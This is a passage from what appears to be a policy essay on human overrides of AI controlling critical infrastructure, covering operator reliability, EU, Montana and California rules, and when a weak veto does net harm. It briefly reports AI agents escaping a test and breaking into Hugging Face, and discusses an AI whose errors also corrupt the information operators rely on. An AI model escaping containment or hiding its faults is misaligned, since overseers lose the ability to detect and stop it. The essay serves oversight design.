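In otherwise good conditions, an operator who practises once a year has a failure probability of about 0.02. Practising once in ten years raises it to almost 0.09, just low enough to earn credit for a failure probability of 0.1. Missing or misleading displays multiply the error rate by 20. The failure probability is then 0.44 with yearly practice and 0.19 even with practice four times a year, both too high for any credit. Written procedures that are at most 75 per cent accurate, which Bridges and colleagues consider normal in the industry, have the same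 effect. By their own method, an ordinary plant would therefore have to improve before it could claim the 0.1.

They prefer drills to calculation and report results from three companies. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Operators responded correctly and in time in all 98 tests, which covered 12 alarm responses. Their average times ranged from about 2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

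However, each response was tested only 5 to 12 times. Five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. Pooling all 98 tests lowers the upper limit to about 3 per cent, but that assumes the operators and alarms were similar enough to combine. As Bridges and colleagues acknowledge, the tests also did not measure whether operators would have noticed an alarm, because the cards told them there was one. Noticing the alarm was the step most likely to fail in the invented example above.

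Real alarms can be harder to notice than a card. In the 11 minutes before one refinery explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. HSE's report on the explosion recommended that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

### When the AI also misinforms the operator

The process-safety figures assume that the operator receives accurate information about a fault elsewhere. But an AI may also produce the information the operator uses to judge its actions, so one error could both cause the danger and hide it. Layer of protection analysis gives no credit for a safeguard that the original fault can disable, so the operator's veto would receive none for such an error.

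Not every dangerous error by the AI will also corrupt the operators' information, and an owner could try to estimate how many do. Suppose operators stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions when their information is sound but only 10 per cent when the AI has corrupted it. If a fifth of the dangerous errors corrupt the information, operators stop 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent overall. They miss 26 per cent, more than two and a half times the 10 per cent that an owner would assume from the standard credit.

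*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure such a dependence between a machine's errors and a reviewer's. Researchers divide the rate at which the reviewer misses the machine's own errors by the rate at which the reviewer misses faults seeded independently of the machine. If operators miss 40 per cent of the AI's own errors but only 10 per cent of seeded faults, the ratio is 4, whereas independent failures would give a ratio of about 1. The paper offers a hypothesis to test, that the ratio will be higher when people see the machine's verdict before forming their own.

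The hard part for an owner is finding the AI's errors without relying on the operators who may have missed them. That again requires an audit of past decisions, using data that did not pass through the AI. Tests should also include seeded faults in which the AI's forecast or summary agrees with its bad order, because a bad order is easier to catch when the rest of the screen is accurate.

The credit of 0.1 does suit some vetoes over AI. At a distillation column, a separate sensor could trigger an alarm when the liquid passes a set level, without using the AI's data or software. The written response could be to switch off the AI and set the valves by hand. If the operator had regular drills, at least 15 minutes to respond and a clear sign that the response was working, this would be much like the alarm responses that engineers already credit. But the credit would cover only high liquid levels,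 not an order that looked normal and triggered no alarm.

The total risk also depends on how often the AI takes a dangerous action. If it took one a month and nothing else could prevent the harm, operators who stopped nine in ten would still let about one accident happen every year. If it took one every ten years, the same operators would let about one accident happen every century. An owner who has measured only the operators therefore can't tell whether the plant is safe enough. The plant may need a better AI or another independent safeguard more than it needs a better veto.

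## What do laws and official guidance require?

Legal requirements for an override of infrastructure AI are mostly weaker than the safety evidence would justify. Five questions make the rules easier to compare:

- Must an override exist?
- Must anyone test it?
- Must the operator get feedback on what the AI is doing and on whether the override worked?
- Must the override have a named and competent holder?
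- Must there be a fallback?

The table applies these questions to the European Union's AI Act, a 2025 Montana law (as introduced and as enacted), two California bills, and the December 2025 guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies.

| Instrument | Override | Testing | Feedback | Holder | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, including a stop | No set test of the stop | On the AI's behaviour, but not on whether a stop worked | Yes | No |
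| Montana, as introduced | Yes | Yes, of the fallback policy | No | No | Yes |
| Montana, as enacted | No | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 833 | Prior approval instead, with an exception | Annual assessment | Real-time monitoring | Yes, a trained employee | No |
| California SB 1011, as introduced | Yes | Of the AI, for 18 months | A log of the AI's actions | Qualified staff | None listed |
| CISA guidance | Recommended | Of the AI, before use | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

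The guidance has the widest scope, but it is voluntary. Of the others, only the AI Act and Montana's enacted version are law, and the relevant parts of the AI Act do not apply yet.

### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to RTR, an Austrian regulator, AI in infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems are classed as high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale, according to *Recital 55* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

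Chemical plants are not on that list, so an AI like the one at Yokkaichi would not qualify under this heading if it ran in Europe. It might qualify under the separate rules for AI in regulated products.

Even in a listed sector, the AI has to be a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An AI that cools the same building to save electricity is harder to classify. So is the hypothetical grid AI described earlier, which protects lines from overload but also helps run the grid day to day.

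The Commission has drafted guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the draft as "a narrow gateway" to that category. If the final version is equally narrow, some AI systems that move valves or switch power lines could fall outside the Act's oversight rules, however much damage a wrong command might do.

### Article 14 and the stop button

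Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
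- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This describes what an operator does reasonably well, but it sets no time limit, failure rate or test interval. A provider could supply a stop button that takes ten seconds to halt a process that can fail in five, and still argue that the button was "appropriate".

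The provision on automation bias is also weak. It requires awareness of the bias, but the 2010 review described earlier found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. A regulator could reply that oversight must also be effective, and ask whether operators catch faults planted to test them.

Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. Read literally, the article requires the AI system to halt safely, but this could leave out the equipment it controls. For example, an AI could shut down correctly while the column it was running floods. The Act's preamble favours built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which are close to the independent switch recommended earlier, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own.

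With some exceptions, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately verify a match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The article has no comparable rule for an AI that controls part of the electricity supply.

Providers must also assess their oversight measures in the technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. Perez objects that these duties apply before the system goes into service. They may expose a badly designed stop function but would do little about one that a later software update disables.

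Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a provider who follows one meets the requirements it covers. The standards for high-risk AI fell behind schedule, which is one reason the Commission proposed postponing the rules. The content of these standards may determine whether regulators rely on the checklists or the trials that Langer and colleagues compare. Infrastructure may need its own standards. CISA and its partners warn that current international AI standards mostly concern office-type information technology.

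### The owner's duties

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which at a plant is normally the owner. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

"Authority" may prove the most useful word there, since an operator who must get a manager's permission before stopping the AI arguably lacks it. But the article also leaves the owner free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum number of staff. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

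The owner must also monitor the AI, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. The owner must then notify the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises such products. Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger", because the provider writes the instructions and the owner decides whether there is a reason to stop. This is a serious weakness when oversight is poor, because the owner will see few reasons to suspend the AI if operators miss most of its errors.

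Public authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system within a deadline of up to 15 working days, but they cannot press the stop button themselves. Providers must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Those periods may suit an investigation, but operators in the Iberian blackout had less than a minute to respond. Any real-time intervention would have to come from the owner's staff or equipment.

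An owner can also become a provider without intending to. Perez explains that a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. The original provider must still cooperate, mainly by helping to show that the system complies with the Act. An owner whose engineers rework a vendor's AI could therefore be responsible for a stop that depends on a model the vendor still runs.

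### The postponed dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the duties were due to start. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and other stand-alone uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

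McCann FitzGerald notes that the Act will not cover high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. A private water company that installs such a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. Systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

This gives private owners a reason to install early and then avoid changing the design. It also leaves unclear how to treat AI that its vendor retrains every month. A single update might be too small to count as a significant change, even if two years of updates make the system behave very differently.

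### Montana's missing shutdown duty

In January 2025, Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced SB 212, the Right to Compute Act. Its main purpose was to limit government restrictions on owning and using computing technology, but as introduced, it also included a much more practical rule for AI in critical infrastructure.

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, would have required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to have a risk management policy that included a fallback for running the facility without the AI, to review the policy annually, and to test it. "Reasonable" is vague, but a single time limit would have been hard to set for both a power grid and a water works.

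An amendment published by the Montana Legislature, which Zolnikov himself requested, removed all of these duties in the Senate committee. The enacted section, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the organisation writes after deploying the AI. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets this requirement.

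NIST's framework calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system, as Perez notes. But Montana's law requires a policy only to consider such guidance. An owner could decide that its plant needed no such mechanism and still argue that its policy was reasonable.

The amendment also narrowed the kinds of AI covered. The final version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, "a consequential decision", but does not define that phrase. In other American AI laws, the phrase often refers to decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, so an owner might argue that opening a valve does not count. The Act also excludes AI that performs "a narrow procedural task", which could describe much of industrial control.

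Another change could make it harder to restore the lost duty. The Act allows the state and its local governments to restrict computing only where necessary for a "compelling government interest". The introduced bill gave the ability to shut down an AI and return a facility to human control as an example of such an interest. The enacted version instead gives the example of a facility developing a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a county could still defend a rule requiring a tested override, but without an example in the Act that directly supports it.

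Some supporters still describe the law as if it contained the duties that legislators removed. In a 2026 post urging Michigan to pass a similar law, the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute, writes that Montana requires "a shutdown mechanism allowing reversion to human control within a reasonable time" and an annual risk-management review. The confusion is understandable because the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the law under a title that includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

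Montana's enacted text requires a document but does not guarantee a shutdown. Legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina took up similar bills in 2026, so other states could copy the text in the mistaken belief that it does.

### California's two bills

California state senator Jerry McNerney tried to require human approval before AI acts. His first bill, SB 833, covered state agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, but not private utilities. It would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve each plan or action before the AI carried it out. Each agency would also have had to assess its AI systems every year and put at least one trained employee in charge of oversight. CalMatters' *SB 833* gives the bill's text and history.

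The bill would have let an agency skip prior approval if its oversight staff found that requiring approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation, provided the agency periodically reviewed the AI's actions. That exception was sensible for fast systems, but the bill did not require a veto in place of approval, so the people monitoring the AI in real time might have had no power to stop it.

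An earlier version of the bill would also have required reports of harmful AI incidents, including failures that needed manual intervention to prevent harm. Each report would have described how well human oversight had worked, which is the evidence missing from Yokkaichi and Fadhili. Industry groups led by TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the reports could expose confidential information to attackers. They also argued that the bill was unclear about who had to report, and that tight deadlines would distract companies from fixing the problem.

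McNerney removed the reporting rules in July 2025. The security objection to them was reasonable for details of a particular plant's weaknesses, but much weaker for statewide totals, which would have been enough to show how often oversight failed.

Supporters of the remaining bill included the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which argued that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". The main remaining difficulty was the cost of compliance for state agencies, which legislative staff estimated might total tens of millions of dollars a year. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it on 13 August 2026. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill.

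McNerney's second bill, SB 1011, covered electric and gas utilities. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) analyses the version he introduced in February 2026. That version would have required utilities to let qualified staff override any automated decision system. For high-risk systems, a person would have had to approve every result, and a licensed engineer would have had to approve engineering decisions. Utilities would also have had to log what their systems did and try out new ones for 18 months, with a person approving every change.

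Unions representing engineers and utility workers sponsored the bill. McNerney argued that unchecked AI could cause equipment failures and blackouts. Opponents replied that the bill's definition of an automated decision system covered far more than AI, and the committee's staff largely agreed.

Their best example was the automatic recloser, which cuts power to a line when it detects a fault and restores it if the fault was temporary. If a recloser had to wait for a person to approve each action, a damaged line could stay live and start a wildfire. Valves that shut off gas during an earthquake raised the same problem. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities.

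That objection is enough to reject the bill's original wording, but it doesn't refute the case for letting people override AI. Legislators could have exempted established protective devices and kept the override, the log and the trial period for systems that learn from data. The committee's staff instead suggested that the state's utilities regulator write standards for AI models and have the power to prohibit unsafe models. Legislators amended the bill in April and May. On 28 May 2026 McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

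### Voluntary guidance for operational technology

CISA and its partners address several problems that the laws leave out. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

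As a fallback, they recommend mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to older automation or manual control. Owners should set thresholds for making that switch, for example when the AI's performance drops too far. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include those steps in their safety and emergency procedures. Contracts for equipment with built-in AI should specify when the AI features can be turned off and leave that control with the owner.

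CISA and its partners warn that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They suggest training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also recommend logging the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines, which would help investigators tell whether a person or the AI moved a valve.

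The agencies' guidance on testing concentrates on the AI. They want owners to start testing away from the live plant, move to realistic trials with physical equipment, and keep validating the AI afterwards. They do not say how often to proof-test the override or how quickly a shift should be able to regain manual control. An owner could follow most of the guidance without ever pressing the stop button while the plant is running.

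According to its disclaimer, the document imposes no requirements. Older binding rules, including the grid and refinery rules on operator authority described earlier, still apply to some of the same facilities. A court might also treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful owner would do, but that would help only after an accident.

### Forty instruments and seven binding stops

Perez looked for stopping requirements in forty AI laws, standards, international agreements and company policies. Only seven contained a binding one: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law.

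That proportion slightly understates what the law requires. The forty include 13 American statutes on companion chatbots, as well as company policies and international principles that were never meant to be binding. The seven are almost half of the 15 other national and regional instruments. Perez also left out laws that regulate an existing activity in which people now use AI, so rules written for grids and refineries would not appear.

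But a binding stop does not always stop a running AI system. California's Transparency Act, for example, can require a company to stop using a system that has lost its ability to label AI-generated content. Only three of the seven provide a way to halt an AI system in operation:

| Law | Who can stop a running system | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer or the owner | When the overseer decides, or when the owner has reason to see a risk |
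| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must act; authorities can order a suspension | After a serious incident |

Korea's law gives the government a power that the EU's law does not, but so many officials hold it that nobody is clearly responsible for using it. Vietnam's rules assign the duties more completely than any other national instrument in the survey, but they apply mainly after an incident has happened, so they are better at limiting harm than preventing it.

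None of the forty fully settles how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to restart. Coordination matters when several companies run parts of the same system. For example, a vendor might host an AI model while the owner's server runs the agent that uses it and a local controller moves the valves. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but instructions already sent to the controller may still take effect. The EU's rules specify whom each company must notify, but nobody has to confirm that the whole system has stopped.

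Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping an AI system quickly, because cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require a provider to keep records when it stops a service over a major security threat, but they cover consumer products. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large AI developers, but not plant owners, to preserve a stopped model and its operating data.

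The gap on restarting may be the easiest for legislators to close, because they could copy the aviation rules for grounded aircraft described earlier.

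## Is a weak veto better than none?

Where the law requires only that an override exist, an owner can comply with one that stops some dangerous actions and misses many others. Such a veto can prevent a few accidents and still be worse than none, because operators can override an AI that is working properly, and owners may trust the AI with more than they would without a veto.

### How a veto can do harm

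In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. They follow bad recommendations, and when judges and police officers override an algorithm, they tend to make the outcome worse. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it should have rejected and then blame the person assigned to catch its mistakes.

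Policies that require human oversight of AI remain popular. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

The same thing could happen on a power grid. Suppose tests show that an AI gives a dangerous order about once a month. Without a veto, the owner would probably refuse to connect it. With one, a manager can argue that operators will catch those orders, and the owner may agree to connect it. If operators catch half of them, the grid will carry out about six dangerous orders a year that it would have avoided without the AI. Green's evidence mostly concerns decisions about people, and grid operators have better training and instruments than many officials do. But a manager who overestimates those operators could still get an AI connected that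 makes the grid less safe.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object to the assumption that human and machine strengths add up. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining a person and a machine can instead combine their weaknesses. When a regulator adds a person to supply the judgement that a machine lacks, the person may slow the machine down and still have no time to use that judgement because the machine works too fast.

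Their examples include the destroyer USS John S. McCain. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so in August 2017 the captain was using it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and let one crew station accidentally take over the steering from another. The screen showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had good reason to distrust the automation, but switching to manual mode made the ship more dangerous.

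Operators also override automation when it is right. At Three Mile Island, misleading instruments led operators to cut back the emergency cooling water that pumps had automatically started supplying. Weak vetoes probably carry more of this risk than strong ones, because operators who lack the information to recognise a dangerous order also can't tell when a strange-looking order is sound.

### What a weak veto can still do

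Green does not conclude that agencies should remove people, and acknowledges some evidence for keeping them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child welfare staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault.

People can sometimes stop a failure they have never heard of. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali for Jakarta with a faulty sensor, and MCAS, the software described earlier, kept pushing the plane's nose down. The pilots did not know MCAS existed. Crootof and colleagues write that Boeing had misled the US regulator about it, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand.

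The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, did not use the switches, and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Counting the Ethiopian Airlines crash, MCAS misfired on three known flights, and the switches saved one. That is a poor record for a safeguard, but everyone on the first flight survived because of the switches.

The first crew did not mention using the switches in their written fault report, and the aircraft returned to service. Unless someone finds out why an override was needed, a successful one protects only the people present at the time.

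ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) calculates that pilots step in to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. Airlines had about 629,000 successful flights per accident between 2007 and 2016, and pilots manage a malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights, which makes about 126,000 interventions per accident. Human error contributes to up to 80 per cent of accidents, so the paper divides 126,000 by 0.8 to get about 157,000.

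ALPA is a pilots' union, and its calculation counts every malfunction that a crew handled as a rescue. Most were probably minor. If one in 10,000 would otherwise have ended in a crash, pilots prevented about 16 accidents for each one they contributed to, but at one in a million, they prevented fewer than they contributed to. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a simulator study by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that there is little or no data on how many accidents crews avert. Pilots also fly constantly and train for emergencies, so even a favourable figure would be weak evidence about an operator who has never used an override.

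Even if operators would probably miss a single bad order, a veto can still limit a fault that recurs. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each bad order, and the AI repeats the same mistake every day. The chance that they miss it 20 times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. On average they would stop it on the tenth day, whereas without a veto it might continue for months. This assumes that they are as likely to notice the mistake each day, however often they have missed it before, but operators who have come to regard it as normal may never notice it.

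Someone outside the control room may be the first to notice a mistake, and it then matters whether a person can act on their complaint. Michigan once ran an automated system that accused people of unemployment fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, it sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. No official took part. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed.

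The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the review may not explain the whole gap. A 44 per cent error rate is also still terrible, but even this poor check probably spared many people. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Residents who report foul-smelling water or repeated power cuts likewise need to be able to reach someone with the authority to stop the AI, even if that person would not have noticed the problem alone.

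### The break-even point

Whether a veto helps overall depends on how many dangerous actions it stops and how many more its presence encourages. Suppose an AI without a veto would take N dangerous actions a year, each of which causes an accident. A veto stops a share s of them. But because the veto exists, the owner gives the AI more authority, which multiplies the number of dangerous actions by k. The number of accidents is then:

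N × k × (1 − s)

This is more than N, the number without a veto, when:

k > 1 ÷ (1 − s)

A veto that stops half of all dangerous actions, as in the invented example earlier, does net harm if having it more than doubles the number attempted. A veto that stops a tenth does net harm if it raises that number by more than about 11 per cent.

Mistaken overrides lower the limit further. If operators stop a tenth of dangerous actions, the veto prevents one in ten of the accidents the AI would have caused. It does net harm if cancelling sound actions causes more accidents than that, even when the AI takes no more dangerous actions than before.

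An owner does not have to be reckless to pass the break-even point. Suppose it widens the AI's authority until it believes that accidents are back at the level it accepted without a veto. If it believes that operators stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions, the usual assumption in process safety, it will tolerate ten times as many. The real change in accidents is then:

(1 − actual share stopped) ÷ (1 − share the owner believes operators stop)

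| Share the owner believes operators stop | Actual share | Accidents compared with no veto |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The same |
| 90% | 50% | 5 times as many |
| 90% | 10% | 9 times as many |
| 50% | 50% | The same |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 times as many |

Overestimating a veto therefore does more damage than the veto's weakness itself. Suppose a veto stops only half of dangerous actions. Accidents do not increase if the owner knows this and plans accordingly, but there are five times as many if the owner thinks the veto stops nine in ten.

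A weak veto can be worse than none if it replaces a stronger safeguard. If an owner removes a protective system that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous actions and relies instead on a veto that stops 50, there will be 50 times as many accidents as before.

The calculation does not cover an owner who would use the AI only with a veto. For that owner, the right comparison is with how the plant ran before. People who set two valves by hand around the clock also make mistakes, so an AI with a weak veto might still be safer than manual control.

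### Do owners relax other safeguards?

Nobody seems to have measured k for an AI in critical infrastructure, but there are individual cases in which a company relied on a person instead of an automatic safeguard. The clearest is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune 2018, citing preliminary findings by US crash investigators). Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene but did not design the system to alert her. The investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* confirms that Volvo's collision warning and braking systems were not active.

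The self-driving Uber's computer determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* estimated that braking then could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 miles an hour. At that speed, it would have hit the pedestrian with less than a third of the energy.

Uber said it disabled the system to prevent erratic braking, so it might have done so even without a driver in the car. But without a driver, Uber would have found it much harder to justify putting the car on a public road with no emergency braking. Boeing made a similar choice with MCAS. It let the software act on data from a single sensor, and assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and correct any unwanted tail movement.

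The law sometimes rewards companies for including a person. Crootof and colleagues explain that American medical software can avoid review as a medical device if it only advises a health professional who can check the basis for its advice. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified. European data protection law imposes extra duties on "solely automated" decisions, which also gives companies a reason to add a person. The company benefits even when the oversight does not work if that person takes the blame, as in the moral crumple zone described earlier.

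These cases make it likely that a human check sometimes leads companies to drop other protection, but they cannot show how often, because critics and journalists write about the failures and not about owners who added a veto and kept their other protection. The effect is probably smaller in the process industries, where standards limit how much risk reduction an owner can credit to its operators. It may be larger where an owner can cite "human oversight" without an engineer having to estimate how much it reduces risk.

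A veto that stops only a tenth of dangerous actions is better than none only if k stays below 1.11, and an owner's confidence would plausibly push it higher. A veto that stops half allows a larger k. A weak veto is probably better than none if the owner makes every other safety decision as though the veto did not exist, but otherwise it may well be worse.

### Protection that does not depend on noticing

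An owner who plans this way needs other measures for the dangerous actions that operators will miss. Gaube and colleagues also treat human oversight as one layer of risk management, because oversight cannot address every risk.

Automatic protection that is independent of the AI acts faster than any operator can. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* accepts fully automatic operation for tasks such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, provided there are preset limits and a fallback. It also points to international technical guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI. Similarly, Crootof and colleagues note that stock markets now have automatic tripwires that halt trading when algorithms start acting unusually.

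Independent protection can also work when nobody knows whose AI is causing the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but it didn't trace the intrusion to them until four days later.

People still have to decide what an automatic protection system measures and when it acts, and they have to maintain it. They also have to deal with dangers that no sensor detects. For example, a relay can disconnect an overloaded line, but it cannot detect that a repair crew is about to switch off a neighboring line.

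**Hard limits on the AI's actions** can prevent a dangerous order from taking effect, or give operators time to stop it. Perez makes a similar point about trains. The physics of braking determines how long a train takes to stop from a given speed, and no rule can change that. But a speed limit can keep trains slow enough to stop in time. An owner can set a limit for an AI in the same way:

fastest safe change = change the process can tolerate ÷ time operators need to respond

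If the level in a column can move 12 percentage points before it causes harm, and operators need 40 minutes to notice and correct a problem, the AI should not be able to move the setpoint faster than 0.3 points a minute. This limit should be set in the local controller, where the AI cannot change it.

A limit like this may also block a fast correction the plant needs, and it does not prevent several permitted actions from causing harm together. People have to set the limits and judge when to revise them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* calls this role "human-in-command", and recommends it especially for crises, when past data may be a poor guide and somebody has to decide which customers or services come first. It argues that people are better at interpreting unfamiliar situations and improvising, though stress and too much information impair their judgement.

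Requiring approval only for irreversible decisions avoids most of the work of approving everything. If an AI makes 288 decisions a day and five cannot be undone, an operator can spend ten minutes on each of those five and finish in under an hour. If nobody is at the screen, the AI does not carry out those five. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* recommends requiring approval for restoring service after a failure and for reconfiguring a network.

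Somebody has to decide which steps count as irreversible, and a series of small reversible changes can add up to an irreversible one. Requiring approval is a poor choice where waiting is dangerous, as it may be on an overloaded power line.

Automatic reversion to simpler control does not require an operator to notice a problem. Google's data centres already have a version of this. The trigger could be old data, two sensors that disagree or a broken constraint. The AI need not shut down completely. Perez describes "soft stops" that take away a system's permissions or access to tools, so an AI could lose control of the valves but keep supplying forecasts.

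Reversion will not catch a bad decision if the AI's data is good and the decision breaks no constraint. It also needs an older system that can do the job, which Yokkaichi does not have. People have to maintain that system, and after a reversion they have to find out what went wrong and decide when the AI may resume control.

Widening the AI's authority in stages limits the damage from unforeseen mistakes. An owner can start by using the AI only for advice, then let it make small changes on one unit, and expand its range only when the evidence is good. Yokogawa started this way at Yokkaichi, where operators entered the settings the AI recommended before it controlled the valves itself.

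Early success is limited evidence that an AI is safe. An AI that makes 288 decisions a day makes 8,640 in a 30-day month. If all of them are sound, the owner can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about one in 2,880, which would still allow a dangerous error every ten days. The owner therefore has to make each stage longer when the next one could cause more harm, and must be willing to go back a stage.

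People have to decide whether the evidence justifies the next stage. Green proposes an alternative to relying on individual overseers that would make this decision more demanding. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

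A safety regulator could review the veto at a private power company or chemical plant. Before giving the AI more authority, the owner would have to show the regulator results from seeded faults and from drills without the AI. If operators caught only half of the faults, the owner would have to improve the veto, add other protection or keep the AI at its current stage.
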